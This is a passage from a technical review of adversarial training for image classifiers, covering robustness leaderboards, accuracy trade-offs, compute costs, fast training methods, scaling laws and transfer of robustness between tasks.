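Four of the 98 models on that track also have little robustness, with robust accuracy below 2%. The smallest loss among the track's exact matches, 2.18 points, belongs to a ResNet-18 with 90.84% clean accuracy and only 1.35% robust accuracy. The model furthest behind the best ordinary one is a five-layer network with 44.73% clean accuracy, which its developers built so that they could prove its robustness.

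The ImageNet average is the most reliable of the four, because all 30 architecture matches are exact and 29 of the robust models were trained without extra data by RobustBench's definition. But the loss of 8.52 points may be an underestimate, because Bunzel used the original published weights for many ordinary networks, and newer training recipes make the same networks more accurate.

A controlled comparison would train standard and robust networks on the same data with the same recipe. In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) made a similar comparison between methods of adversarial training, keeping the architecture and data augmentation fixed. They found that several methods raised robust accuracy but made the model's uncertainty a poorer guide to which predictions were wrong. This matters when a system passes uncertain cases to a person, because a confident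 mistake goes unchecked.

### The current leaders

Bunzel identifies the most robust model on the main CIFAR-10 track as a network with 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy. By April 2026, that network was second on RobustBench, because a stronger attack had reduced its robust accuracy to 73.10%. The network from Bartoldson and colleagues' scaling study was first, with 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy.

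The second-placed model is Bartoldson and colleagues' network with an added component called MeanSparse, which removes small variations in the network's features. MeanSparse appeared to raise robust accuracy by about 1.6 points under AutoAttack. The gain disappeared under a stronger attack that used an approximate gradient for the component, much as Athalye and colleagues had done for cleaning filters.

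On CIFAR-100, Bunzel's top model also uses MeanSparse, and its robust accuracy also fell under stronger attacks, from 44.78% to 42.25%. The leader on RobustBench is the same network without MeanSparse, at 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy. Bunzel's top models on the other two tracks also use MeanSparse, so their AutoAttack scores may be too high as well.

The measured loss of accuracy also depends on which ordinary model is used for comparison. The CIFAR-10 leader's clean accuracy is 5.8 points below that of the best ordinary model, but only 1.1 points below that of RobustBench's own ordinary network, a WideResNet-28-10 with 94.78% clean accuracy. That network is smaller than the leader and was trained without the leader's 300 million synthetic images.

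### Mixing a robust and an ordinary classifier

Developers can recover some clean accuracy by running an ordinary classifier alongside the robust one. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, combined two existing classifiers without retraining either. Their mixture scores each label $i$ as

$$(1-\alpha)\,g_i(x)+\alpha\,h_i(x),$$

where $g_i$ and $h_i$ are the probabilities from the ordinary and robust classifiers, and α is between ½ and 1.

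The method works because robust classifiers are usually much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. Ordinary classifiers under attack often give a wrong label a probability close to 1. Bai and colleagues therefore discard the ordinary classifier's confidence and give its chosen label a probability of 1. If the two classifiers disagree, the method picks the robust classifier's label when the robust classifier's probability for that label exceeds its probability for the ordinary classifier's label by more than $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$.

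For example, let α be 0.6, so the robust classifier needs a lead of more than 0.67. Here the two classifiers disagree about a photograph of a cat:

| Photograph | Ordinary classifier's choice | Robust classifier | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Cat | Cat 0.30, dog 0.50 | Cat 0.58, dog 0.30 |
| Attacked | Dog | Cat 0.85, dog 0.10 | Cat 0.51, dog 0.46 |

The mixture is correct in both cases. If the robust classifier keeps the correct label by a large enough margin under every permitted change, the attacker can't make the mixture fail, whatever the ordinary classifier predicts.

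MixedNUTS also widens the difference between the robust classifier's confident and unconfident predictions. It standardises the raw scores, pushes low ones towards zero, raises the results to a power and rescales them. Bai and colleagues choose the three numbers that control these steps, together with α, by trying 512 combinations on a small set of clean and attacked images. They look for the combination that gives the fewest confident mistakes on clean images while keeping a chosen share of the robust classifier's correct answers under attack. The search takes less than ten seconds on a laptop, but preparing 1,000 attacked images takes about an hour on one graphics processor for CIFAR-100 and nearly three for ImageNet.

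On CIFAR-100, the mixture's clean accuracy was 83.08%, 7.86 points above the leading robust model's, and its robust accuracy was 41.80%, 0.87 points below. On CIFAR-10, its clean accuracy was 95.19%, 1.5 points above the current leader's, and its robust accuracy was 69.71%, 4 points below. On ImageNet, it reached 81.48% clean accuracy and 58.50% robust accuracy. Bai and colleagues had to design attacks specifically for the mixture because discarding the ordinary classifier's confidence also removes its usable gradient.

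MixedNUTS has to run two networks on every image, and on CIFAR-10 they have 499.5 million parameters in total. Part of its gain comes from outside data, since developers can choose an ordinary classifier pre-trained on a much larger dataset. The results therefore show that a complete system can lose less accuracy, but the method doesn't reduce the accuracy lost through adversarial training itself.

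Adaptive smoothing, a related method, trains an extra network to help mix the two classifiers. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench lists it at 85.21% clean and 38.72% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy is about 2 points higher than that of MixedNUTS, and its robust accuracy is about 3 points lower.

### Weaker attacks near the decision boundary

Another approach is to change adversarial training so that it loses less accuracy. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied training images close to the classifier's decision boundary, which they defined as correctly classified images that an attacker could push over the boundary with a budget of 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual.

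They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and weakened the attacks on these boundary images. Robust accuracy hardly changed, and clean accuracy improved when they kept a small alteration instead of removing it entirely. Weakening the attacks on all the other images greatly reduced robustness. This suggests that ordinary adversarial training loses some accuracy without gaining robustness, although the experiment covered only one network and dataset.

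Their method, RAAT, therefore uses a small fixed budget for boundary images. It also adds a consistency term to the loss. The training program makes two augmented versions of an image, $x_1$ and $x_2$, for example by cropping it differently, and finds an adversarial version of each, $x_1'$ and $x_2'$. It then trains the classifier $f$ so that

$$f(\lambda x_1'+(1-\lambda)x_2')\approx\lambda f(x_1)+(1-\lambda)f(x_2),$$

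where λ sets the proportions of the blend. This encourages the output to change gradually as the image changes. An older method, Cons-AT, instead asks for the same prediction on the two adversarial versions.

Wang and colleagues trained each method three times and reported these averages, with clean accuracy first and accuracy under AutoAttack second:

| Dataset and network | PGD training | Cons-AT | RAAT |
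|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 82.92%, 46.74% | 83.42%, 47.72% | 83.69%, 47.94% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 87.49%, 50.96% | 86.90%, 50.83% | 87.54%, 51.76% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 56.56%, 25.02% | 58.53%, 25.39% | 58.53%, 25.65% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 59.95%, 27.27% | 60.84%, 27.74% | 59.89%, 27.81% |

These comparisons are better controlled than a leaderboard, but the gains are small. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, RAAT beats Cons-AT by less than 0.3 points on both measures, about the size of the variation between runs. Adding RAAT to ReBAT, a stronger recent method, raises clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.09% to 82.76% and robust accuracy from 50.72% to 51.65%. Bunzel's reference accuracy for an ordinary ResNet-18 is 93.02%, more than nine points above RAAT's clean accuracy.

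### Which classes lose the accuracy

Average losses hide large differences between classes. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, compared ordinary and adversarial training on CIFAR-10, which has the same number of images in every class. For the two hardest and two easiest classes, a ResNet-18 gave these results:

| Class | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Loss in points | Accuracy under PGD, adversarial training |
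|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 88.7% | 65.2% | 23.5 | 17.3% |
| Dog | 90.0% | 73.1% | 16.9 | 33.6% |
| Car | 98.2% | 93.9% | 4.3 | 65.7% |
| Ship | 96.5% | 93.6% | 2.9 | 59.2% |

The classes that lost the most accuracy also gained the least robustness. Xu and colleagues found similar patterns when they used a larger network, the SVHN house-number dataset, ℓ2 attacks or randomised smoothing. They give the example of a traffic-sign recogniser that performs well overall but is inaccurate and easy to attack on a few signs.

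They also proved that adversarial training can widen such differences in a simple task. Each of two classes forms a bell-shaped cloud around its centre, and the harder class is more spread out. The most accurate linear classifier already makes more errors on the harder class. Adversarial training in effect moves the centres closer together by the attacker's budget, which shifts the best boundary towards the harder class.

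For example, suppose each input is a single number. The easy class has a mean of −3 and a standard deviation of 1, and the hard class has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2. The most accurate boundary is at −0.78. If an attacker can shift each input by up to 1, the most robust boundary is at −0.34. Moving the boundary from −0.78 to −0.34 cuts the clean error on the easy class from 1.3% to 0.4% but raises it on the hard class from 3.0% to 4.7%. The average error rises only from 2.1% to 2.6%, so an overall accuracy figure would show little of the change.

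Xu and colleagues' remedy starts from an adversarially trained model and measures its errors on 300 held-out images per class. When a class does much worse than average, the training program gives its errors more weight, trains it with a larger attack budget, or does both. Results on CIFAR-10 were:

| Training | Average clean accuracy | Lowest class | Average accuracy under PGD | Lowest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
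| PGD training | 84.5% | 66.2% | 43.6% | 17.3% |
| More weight | 84.0% | 77.5% | 42.4% | 26.7% |
| Larger budget | 83.1% | 75.1% | 48.1% | 24.5% |
| Both | 83.0% | 73.2% | 47.3% | 30.5% |

Extra weight alone raised the lowest class accuracy on clean images the most, while average clean accuracy fell by half a point. It was less effective against attacks. When Xu and colleagues gave extra weight to the deer class's boundary errors, images of deer became harder to attack, but the classifier mislabelled more unaltered ones. A larger perturbation budget for deer avoided this problem. Using both methods raised the lowest class accuracy under attack by 13 points, which still left it about 17 points below the average.

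Later researchers have considered both the class an image starts from and where an attack pushes it. *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* (2022) balances both during training and reports significantly smaller differences between classes. *Hard Adversarial Example Mining for Improving Robust Fairness* (2023) still described the fairness of adversarially trained models as unsatisfactory and proposed focusing training on hard adversarial examples.

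## What adversarial training costs in compute and data

Adversarial training takes several times as much computing as ordinary training because it requires attacking the model before each update. It also needs far more images for the model's robustness to carry over from the training set to new images. Researchers have reduced the computing with faster attacks, some of which can fail suddenly, and have dealt with the shortage of data mainly by generating artificial images.

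### Counting the passes

Most of the compute in a training step goes to three parts of roughly equal size. The first is the forward pass, which computes the network's output from an image. The other two make up the backward pass, which computes the gradient for the input, working back through the layers towards the pixels, and the gradient for the weights. If each part counts as one unit, an ordinary training step takes 3 units of compute.

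An attack step doesn't update the weights, so it needs only a forward pass and the gradient with respect to the input, which together take 2 units of compute. A training step with seven attack steps therefore takes 7 × 2 + 3 = 17 units, about 5.7 times the 3 units of an ordinary training step.

The ratio of adversarial to ordinary training compute is higher for linear probing. When the backbone is frozen, an ordinary step taklittle more than a forward pass, or about 1 unit, because the gradient stops at the small final layer. Adding seven attack steps raises the total to 15 units.

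Zhao and Bagchi (2025), in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, measured these costs on an A100 graphics processor. They adapted a Swin transformer, a type of image classifier, to Caltech256 in 40 passes through the data:

| Adaptation | Ordinary | With 7-step PGD | Measured ratio | Predicted ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 2.26 hours | 13.50 hours | 6.0 | 5.7 |
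| Linear probing | 0.71 hours | 11.98 hours | 16.9 | 15 |

Freezing the backbone saves little time in adversarial fine-tuning because it removes only 2 of the 17 units, or 12%. Zhao and Bagchi measured a saving of 11%.

Reducing the number of attack steps saves much more. With a single FGSM step, full fine-tuning takes 5 units of compute and linear probing takes 3, so seven-step PGD should take 3.4 times as long for full fine-tuning and 5 times as long for linear probing. The measured ratios were 3.5 and 5.1.

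Stronger adversarial training methods take more compute. Bartoldson and colleagues counted 27 units of compute for a training step that uses TRADES with ten attack steps, nine times as many as for an ordinary training step. One unit is the compute needed to calculate the model's output on one image. The ten attack steps take 20 units, and calculating the output on the original image, which the attack needs for comparison, takes 1. Updating the model on both the original and the altered image takes the other 6.

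### Free training and one-step training

In an ordinary update, the backward pass already goes through nearly every layer, so extending it to the pixels takes almost no extra compute. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues used this in *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019). Their program processes the same batch of images several times in a row. Each time, a single backward pass computes the gradients for both the weights and the pixels, and the program updates the weights and the alteration to the images together. It makes correspondingly fewer passes through the dataset, which keeps the total compute close to that of ordinary training.

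Ghiasi (2022) reports in *Robustness and Understandability of Deep Models* that even two-step PGD training took 3.46 times as long as free training on ImageNet. Repeating each batch a few times hardly affected clean accuracy, but many repeats lowered it sharply.

Another approach is to fix the weaknesses of FGSM. In *Fast Is Better Than Free* (2020), Wong, Rice and Kolter moved each image to a random point within the budget before taking the step. The step is 1.25ε, slightly larger than the budget, and the program then clips the result back to the permitted range. This takes 5 units of compute, about 1.7 times as much as ordinary training.

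### Catastrophic overfitting

The random start is meant to prevent catastrophic overfitting, in which a model suddenly loses robustness to multi-step attacks, often within a single pass through the data. The developer may not notice, because clean accuracy stays high and accuracy against FGSM rises.

Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, tested a CIFAR-10 model after such a collapse. They had trained it with FGSM at a budget of 8/255 and then attacked it with changes of other sizes. For comparison, the table includes a model trained with ten-step PGD:

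| Size of attack | FGSM-trained, under FGSM | FGSM-trained, under PGD | PGD-trained, under FGSM | PGD-trained, under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/255 | 38.17% | 0.19% | 70.87% | 70.50% |
| 5/255 | 91.33% | 0.04% | 64.14% | 63.10% |
| 9/255 | 58.07% | 0.04% | 50.86% | 45.94% |
| 13/255 | 49.33% | 0.07% | 40.66% | 30.32% |

The FGSM-trained model is far more accurate under a one-step attack of 5/255 than under one of 3/255, which should be easier to resist. Its accuracy under the 5/255 attack, 91.33%, is even higher than its accuracy on unaltered images, which averaged about 84% over three runs.

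FGSM relies on the loss rising steadily from the original image to the end of the step. During the collapse, the network changes so that the loss rises, peaks and falls again before the step ends. FGSM's single step then ends past the peak, where the loss is low, while PGD finds the peak by taking smaller steps. Training on FGSM's harmless alterations distorts the loss further, which worsens the collapse.

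A random start varies where the step lands, but it doesn't always make the model robust. In Teymourian and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, training with a random start gave 42.48% accuracy under AutoAttack with one 18-layer network and 0.00% with a larger WideResNet.

Gradient alignment deals with the shape of the loss directly. Andriushchenko and Flammarion introduced it in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020). It adds a penalty to the training loss:

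$$1-\cos\big(\nabla_x L(x),\ \nabla_x L(x+\eta)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a random change within the budget. The penalty is zero when the gradients at the two points have the same direction. Keeping it small makes the loss nearly linear around each image, so one step in the gradient's direction is a good attack. The drawback is the extra work of computing the penalty and its effect on the weights.

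### Fast methods under equal conditions

Papers on fast methods often use different networks and training schedules, which makes their results hard to compare. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, retrained more than twenty versions with the same network, the same 100 passes through the data and no extra images. Some of their CIFAR-10 results, averaged over three runs, were:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time |
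|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.17% | 37.28% | 33 minutes |
| FGSM with random start | 77.66% | 43.09% | 32 minutes |
| Free training | 75.20% | 44.34% | 33 minutes |
| Gradient alignment | 79.39% | 47.99% | 94 minutes |
| LIET | 80.68% | 49.99% | 43 minutes |
| PGD | 85.35% | 44.33% | 116 minutes |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.36% | 50.49% | 117 minutes |

Plain FGSM avoids a score near zero here, probably because Pan and Yao kept the version of each model that did best against PGD on held-out images. That version would have come from before any collapse.

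Good one-step methods can match or surpass plain PGD, as Pan and Yao conclude, but the one-step methods in the benchmark also use weight averaging, which smooths the weights during training. PGD with weight averaging is the fairer comparison, and it is still slightly ahead on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. LIET, an earlier method by Pan, Yao and two colleagues, comes within half a point of it in well under half the time. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes and larger images, LIET leads by 0.11 points, less than the variation between runs.

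Gradient alignment loses its advantage on larger images. On Tiny-ImageNet it took about 10 hours, compared with 8 for PGD with weight averaging, and its accuracy under AutoAttack was about two points lower. Some other fast methods save time by using more memory. FGSM-PGI, which reuses gradient information from earlier in training, needed 18.57 gigabytes on Tiny-ImageNet, four times as much as PGD.

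Several methods also worked on one dataset but failed on another. NuAT, which penalises a model for changing its predictions near each image, scored 50.10% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 but 14.41% on CIFAR-100, about half the score of PGD with weight averaging.

### SORA and the hidden cost of tuning

Teymourian and colleagues argue that a method is not fast if developers have to run it several times to find settings that work. The unit count supports this. A run with one attack step uses 5 units per image and a ten-step PGD run uses 23, so five one-step runs use more compute than one PGD run.

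They tried to fix older methods on PathMNIST, a set of small images of colorectal tissue in nine classes. Gradient alignment reached at most 8.65% accuracy under PGD across five penalty strengths. N-FGSM, which uses a larger random start, improved from 18.84% to 37.08% when they halved its step size. The same change lowered its score on CIFAR-10 from 48.73% to 39.84%, so a developer would have to tune the step size for each dataset.

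Their own method, SORA, adjusts the step size during training. Consider the loss along a single direction. If its slope is $g$ at the start of a step of size $\alpha$ and $g'$ at the end, and the slope changes at a constant rate, the loss peaks at a distance of

$$\alpha^*=\frac{\alpha}{1-g'/g}.$$

If the slope has halved by the end of the step, the peak is twice as far from the starting point as the step went. If the slope has reversed to $-g$, the step was twice as long as it should have been.

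For a whole image, SORA replaces $g'/g$ with an average over all the colour values, uses a constant of about 5/255 in place of $\alpha$, and limits the result to twice the budget. It then draws a separate random step between zero and $\alpha^*$ for each colour value, so that the network can't adapt to one fixed size of change. The slopes come from backward passes that training performs anyway, and SORA uses a running average from earlier batches, so it needs no more passes than FGSM.

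SORA gave these results on 18-layer networks with the same settings throughout. Clean accuracy is listed first and accuracy under AutoAttack second. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

| Dataset | N-FGSM | SORA |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 79.05%, 43.95% | 79.90%, 43.83% |
| ImageNet-100 | 49.38%, 15.52% | 57.26%, 18.56% |
| PathMNIST | 74.86%, 1.90% | 84.88%, 35.54% |

SORA gains almost nothing on CIFAR-10, where ten-step PGD is still more robust at 46.15%. Its large gain on PathMNIST is weaker evidence than its ImageNet-100 result, because Teymourian and colleagues chose two of SORA's three settings on PathMNIST and did no tuning on ImageNet-100. Across the 27 combinations of settings they tried on PathMNIST, SORA's accuracy under PGD ranged from 19.90% to 46.85%, so it can also need tuning.

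### Attacking only some of the images

A developer can also keep the multi-step attack but use it on fewer images. In *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025) attacked a quarter of each batch and trained on the rest unaltered. Their better method favours images with a small margin, where the correct label's score is close to the highest score among the other labels. These images are near the decision boundary, where an attack is most likely to succeed.

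On CIFAR-10, this method scored 79.32% on clean images and 40.25% under 40-step PGD, compared with 78.73% and 38.02% when every image was attacked. The choice of images mattered, since attacking a random quarter gave 71.28% and 30.23%.

Attacking a quarter of the images with ten steps cut measured training time by 22%, from 255.62 to 198.53 minutes, although Ye and colleagues describe this as nearly a twofold reduction. By the unit count, the work should have fallen further, from 23 units to about 9.

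Ye and colleagues' robustness figures also need checking with a stronger attack. An ordinarily trained network kept 11.55% accuracy in their test, whereas Teymourian and colleagues' ordinarily trained networks fell to 0.00% under PGD with only ten steps. Ye and colleagues list AutoAttack among their tests but report no results from it.

### One-step fine-tuning from a robust backbone

One-step training is much safer when the model is already robust. Zhao and Bagchi started with two transformers adversarially pre-trained on ImageNet at a perturbation budget of 4/255. They fine-tuned the models on five datasets using FGSM without a random start or any penalty, and compared the results with those of seven-step PGD.

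FGSM caused no catastrophic overfitting at a budget of 4/255 or 8/255. For the Swin transformer, the averages over all five datasets and four ways of fine-tuning were:

| Budget | Robust accuracy, FGSM compared with PGD | Clean accuracy, FGSM compared with PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0.39 points lower | 0.35 points higher | About a quarter |
| 8/255 | 1.39 points lower | 1.21 points higher | About a quarter |

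These robustness figures come from ten-step PGD. Zhao and Bagchi report each model at the point where it scored best on the test set, which inflates the results for both methods. AutoAttack gave similar results on the two datasets where they used it, with average gaps of 0.1 to 0.5 points.

The fixes that one-step adversarial training needs when a model is trained from scratch did not improve accuracy here. On Caltech256 at 8/255, plain FGSM and gradient alignment both averaged 53.68% accuracy under PGD, and FGSM with a random start averaged 53.28%. Gradient alignment took 51% more time.

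Single-step training with FGSM can collapse at large perturbation budgets, and the threshold depends on how much of the model the developer changes. Full fine-tuning began to collapse at 12/255, adapters at 16/255 and bias-only tuning at 24/255. Linear probing did not collapse even at 32/255. Zhao and Bagchi suggest that changing fewer weights limits how much the network can distort its loss. Even without a collapse, a single step becomes a poor attack at large budgets. At 32/255, linear probing with FGSM kept only 5.01% robust accuracy, less than half of what it kept with PGD.

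To show that the starting weights matter, Zhao and Bagchi trained a network from scratch on Caltech256 with FGSM at 8/255, and its accuracy under PGD fell almost to zero. They used a ResNet-50 because training a transformer from scratch took too much compute, so the comparison changes the architecture as well as the starting weights. They cite other studies in which transformers trained from scratch also collapsed.

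FGSM is especially useful for the two-stage method of Hua and colleagues, which trains the head on adversarial images before fine-tuning the whole model. On photographs of dog breeds, with perturbations of up to 4/255, training took 182 minutes with FGSM in both stages and 749 minutes with PGD in both, while robust accuracy was nearly the same (64.56% with FGSM and 64.64% with PGD).

### Robust overfitting and synthetic images

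Multi-step training can cause robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images while it falls on test images. Rice, Wong and Kolter studied the problem in *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2020). Unlike catastrophic overfitting, it can occur even when the training attack is strong. The network learns to resist attacks on images it has seen many times, and this stops helping with new ones.

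Developers can limit the decline by stopping training early, or by saving the model at intervals and keeping the best version. Pan and Yao held back 1,000 of CIFAR-10's training images to choose between versions. Early stopping doesn't supply the extra information that robust learning seems to need, however. In Schmidt and colleagues' theorem, robust learning can require far more information than ordinary learning.

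Synthetic images can supply some of the data that adversarial training needs. A generative model trained on real images produces new ones, so the classifier can keep training without repeating the same images. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so 100 passes through them amount to 5 million examples. Bartoldson and colleagues replaced those repeats with 5 million different synthetic images, and used up to 100 million in their larger experiments. They later trained one network on synthetic images alone, and it reached 93.27% accuracy on clean images and 71.7% under AutoAttack.

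Pan and Yao object that huge synthetic datasets can inflate robustness scores by blurring the boundary between training and test data. They cite *Rethinking RobustBench* (2025), in which they and colleagues asked whether similarity between synthetic and test images gives some models an unfair advantage. This is a good reason to exclude synthetic data when comparing training methods, but a weaker criticism of the models themselves, because new pictures of the same kinds of object should resemble the test images. The advantage would be unfair if the synthetic images included near copies of test images.

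### How far scaling can go

Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) measured how robustness on CIFAR-10 depends on network size and on the number and quality of training images. They made 238 training runs with networks of 6 million to 316 million parameters and seven sources of synthetic images. They measured image quality with FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero for a perfect match. The sources had FID scores from 1.65 to 35.54.

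They fitted several formulas to the results. The main one, with its constants filled in, predicts the loss on attacked test images as

$$L=\frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{9.89\,(1+q)^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}}+0.48\,(1+q)^{0.16},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training images and $q$ the FID. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grow. The third remains however large both become. A separate fit converts the loss to accuracy:

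$$\text{robust accuracy}\approx 1.26-0.75\,L.$$

Their largest network had 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million examples, drawn mostly from 300 million synthetic images with an FID of about 1.7. For these values, the three terms are about 0.06, 0.08 and 0.56, which gives a loss of 0.70 and a robust accuracy of about 74%. The network, the RobustBench leader described earlier, scored 73.71% under AutoAttack, about three points above the previous best.

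Part of that gain came from using the same amount of compute differently. The formulas suggested that earlier researchers had used networks that were too large for their datasets. With the same training compute as the previous leader, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network less than a third the size on more images and reached 71.59%, compared with the leader's 70.69%. A smaller network also takes less compute to run after training.

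Further gains soon require much more compute. Training takes about $7822\,N D$ arithmetic operations, or $1.4\times10^{21}$ for the largest network, excluding the compute needed to generate the images. Under the formula, using ten times as much compute and splitting it well between network and data removes about a quarter of the loss in the first two terms. Starting from the largest network, that would add only about 2.4 points of robust accuracy.

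The third term limits robust accuracy. With perfect synthetic images, the term is 0.48, which corresponds to a maximum of about 90%. Worse images lower the maximum, to about 84% at an FID of 1.65 and 76% at 6.79. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance, which they also put near 90%, would take about $10^{30}$ operations even with unlimited perfect data. That is roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading graphics processors of the time.

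The ceiling is less certain than the fit to the existing runs. It comes from extending a curve fitted to networks with at most 74% robust accuracy, and another of Bartoldson and colleagues' formulas, with a third term of 0.52, would put it at about 87%. The estimate also assumes the same kind of network and training method. They conclude that progress will need better algorithms and architectures, either of which could change the curve. They tested only WideResNets on CIFAR-10, so the constants may not apply to larger photographs or to transformers.

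### Attacked images that no longer fit their labels

A ceiling below 100% might mean that some attacks change what the picture shows. To test this, Bartoldson and colleagues asked three people to label the 2,629 altered test images that their best network had misclassified under AutoAttack. On average, they labelled about 64% correctly, and they did much better on the originals. If they had labelled all of the other 7,371 images correctly, their overall accuracy would have been 90.46%.

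GPT-4, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, also labelled the altered pictures. The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four labellers got it right, or if one person did so with high confidence. This left 727 invalid images. Some were too unclear to recognise. In 39% of the invalid images, the attack had changed the object so that most of the people and the network mistook it for the same wrong one, such as a horse that now looked like a dog.

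This undermines the assumption that a change of 8/255 always preserves the true label. Attacks on ordinary networks usually leave the picture recognisable, but a robust network is harder to fool, so an attack may have to visibly change the object to succeed.

The size of the effect is uncertain. All three people were on the research team, and CIFAR-10 images are so small that some are hard to identify even before an attack. The match between 90.46% and the predicted ceiling may be partly a coincidence, because the ceiling changes by about three points depending on the formula used.

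Removing the 727 invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%. The researchers checked only images that the network had misclassified, so removing the invalid ones could only raise its score. A fair new benchmark would also require checking the images it classified correctly and generating a new set of altered images for each network, because AutoAttack's changes depend on the model under test.

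## Experiments on carrying adversarial robustness to a new task

A classifier for a new task can inherit robustness from its backbone even if the developer never attacks the new task's images during training. Shafahi and colleagues tested this by freezing a backbone that had undergone adversarial training on CIFAR-100 and training a new final layer on unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs. They did the same with an ordinary backbone, and compared both with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 itself. Under 20-step PGD with a budget of 8/255, the results were:

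| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-100 backbone, new final layer | 83.05% | 0.00% |
| Robust CIFAR-100 backbone, new final layer | 72.05% | 17.70% |
| Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 | 87.25% | 45.84% |

The new classifier inherited some robustness, but its clean accuracy was 11 points lower than with the ordinary backbone. Direct adversarial training gave higher robustness and clean accuracy. On a dataset as large as CIFAR-10, reusing a robust backbone saves compute but doesn't give the best model.

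### Which layers carry the robustness

Shafahi and colleagues divided a robust network into 17 blocks to find where its robustness comes from. They reset the last block to random weights and retrained it on unaltered images from the original dataset, then repeated this with the last two blocks, the last three and so on. Retraining only the final blocks did not reduce robustness, and in some cases raised it slightly, but robustness dropped suddenly when they retrained earlier blocks too. This suggests that robustness depends mainly on the features, which fits Nern and colleagues' bound on how much robustness can be lost with a new final layer.

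The researchers also replaced the single new layer with a small network of several layers. With an ordinary ImageNet backbone, accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-100 rose from 0.00% with no hidden layers to 6.61% with five. This gain was probably false, because with the extra layers the classifier fitted the training images perfectly, which can leave PGD with almost no gradient to follow. A Carlini-Wagner attack, which uses a different loss, brought accuracy back to 0.00%. With a robust backbone, the classifier stayed robust under that attack too.

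### Similar tasks and small datasets

Robustness carries over better between similar tasks. Shafahi and colleagues split CIFAR-100 at random into two sets of 50 classes and adversarially trained a backbone on one set. With a new final layer for the same 50 classes, the model reached 64.96% accuracy on clean images and 25.16% under PGD attack, compared with 58.48% and 15.86% with a new final layer for the other 50.

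The averages, 61.72% and 20.51%, are close to the 59.87% and 22.76% of a network adversarially trained on all 100 classes. Shafahi and colleagues say the transferred classifier matches the adversarially trained one. However, each of their two classifiers chooses among only 50 labels, which is easier than choosing among 100.

A backbone trained on broader data loses less clean accuracy. A ResNet-50 adversarially trained on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 5/255, then given a new final layer for CIFAR-10, reached 88.33% clean accuracy, only about two points below the result with an ordinary ImageNet backbone. Its accuracy under PGD was 22.66%, compared with roughly 27% for the original model on ImageNet. A ResNet-50 adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 reached 53.11% under PGD.

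Inheriting robustness from a pretrained model is most useful when the new task has few images. Shafahi and colleagues varied the number of CIFAR-100 images per class and compared freezing a robust ImageNet backbone with adversarially fine-tuning it. With very few images, the frozen backbone had higher clean accuracy and robustness. With more images, adversarial fine-tuning gave higher robustness, but its clean accuracy was lower and training took about three times as long.

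### Changing the backbone without losing its robustness

Full fine-tuning on unaltered images can raise clean accuracy, but it tends to erase the robustness that the backbone learned earlier. Shafahi and colleagues' remedy comes from lifelong learning, which studies how models can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. They add a penalty to the loss for moving the features away from those of the original robust backbone:

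$$L(f(x),y)+\lambda\,\|g(x)-g_0(x)\|_2.$$

Here $g$ is the backbone being fine-tuned, $g_0$ is a frozen copy of the robust original, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They train only the final layer for the first half of the run, then the whole network. Moving from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, they found:

| Penalty strength (λ) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | 89.07% | 0.61% |
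| 0.001 | 86.15% | 4.70% |
| 0.0025 | 81.90% | 15.42% |
| 0.005 | 79.35% | 17.61% |
| 0.1 | 73.39% | 18.62% |
| Frozen backbone | 72.05% | 17.70% |

With λ at 0.005, the network gains seven points of clean accuracy over the frozen backbone and keeps almost the same robustness. The penalty holds the network's features close to the robust backbone's using only unaltered images. This was enough to preserve most of their stability under attack, even though the loss doesn't directly require it.

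The gain was smaller when transferring from one half of CIFAR-100 to the other, where a penalty of 0.01 raised clean accuracy from 58.48% to 63.32% and left accuracy under PGD almost unchanged. These experiments predate AutoAttack and used weaker tests, so the robustness figures are upper limits.

### Adversarial training at both stages

Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, adversarially trained a model on ImageNet and then fine-tuned it on adversarial examples from CIFAR. This gave higher robustness than adversarial training on CIFAR alone. Shafahi and colleagues likewise found that, on their subsets of CIFAR-100, adversarially fine-tuning a robust model gave higher robustness and clean accuracy than adversarial training from scratch.

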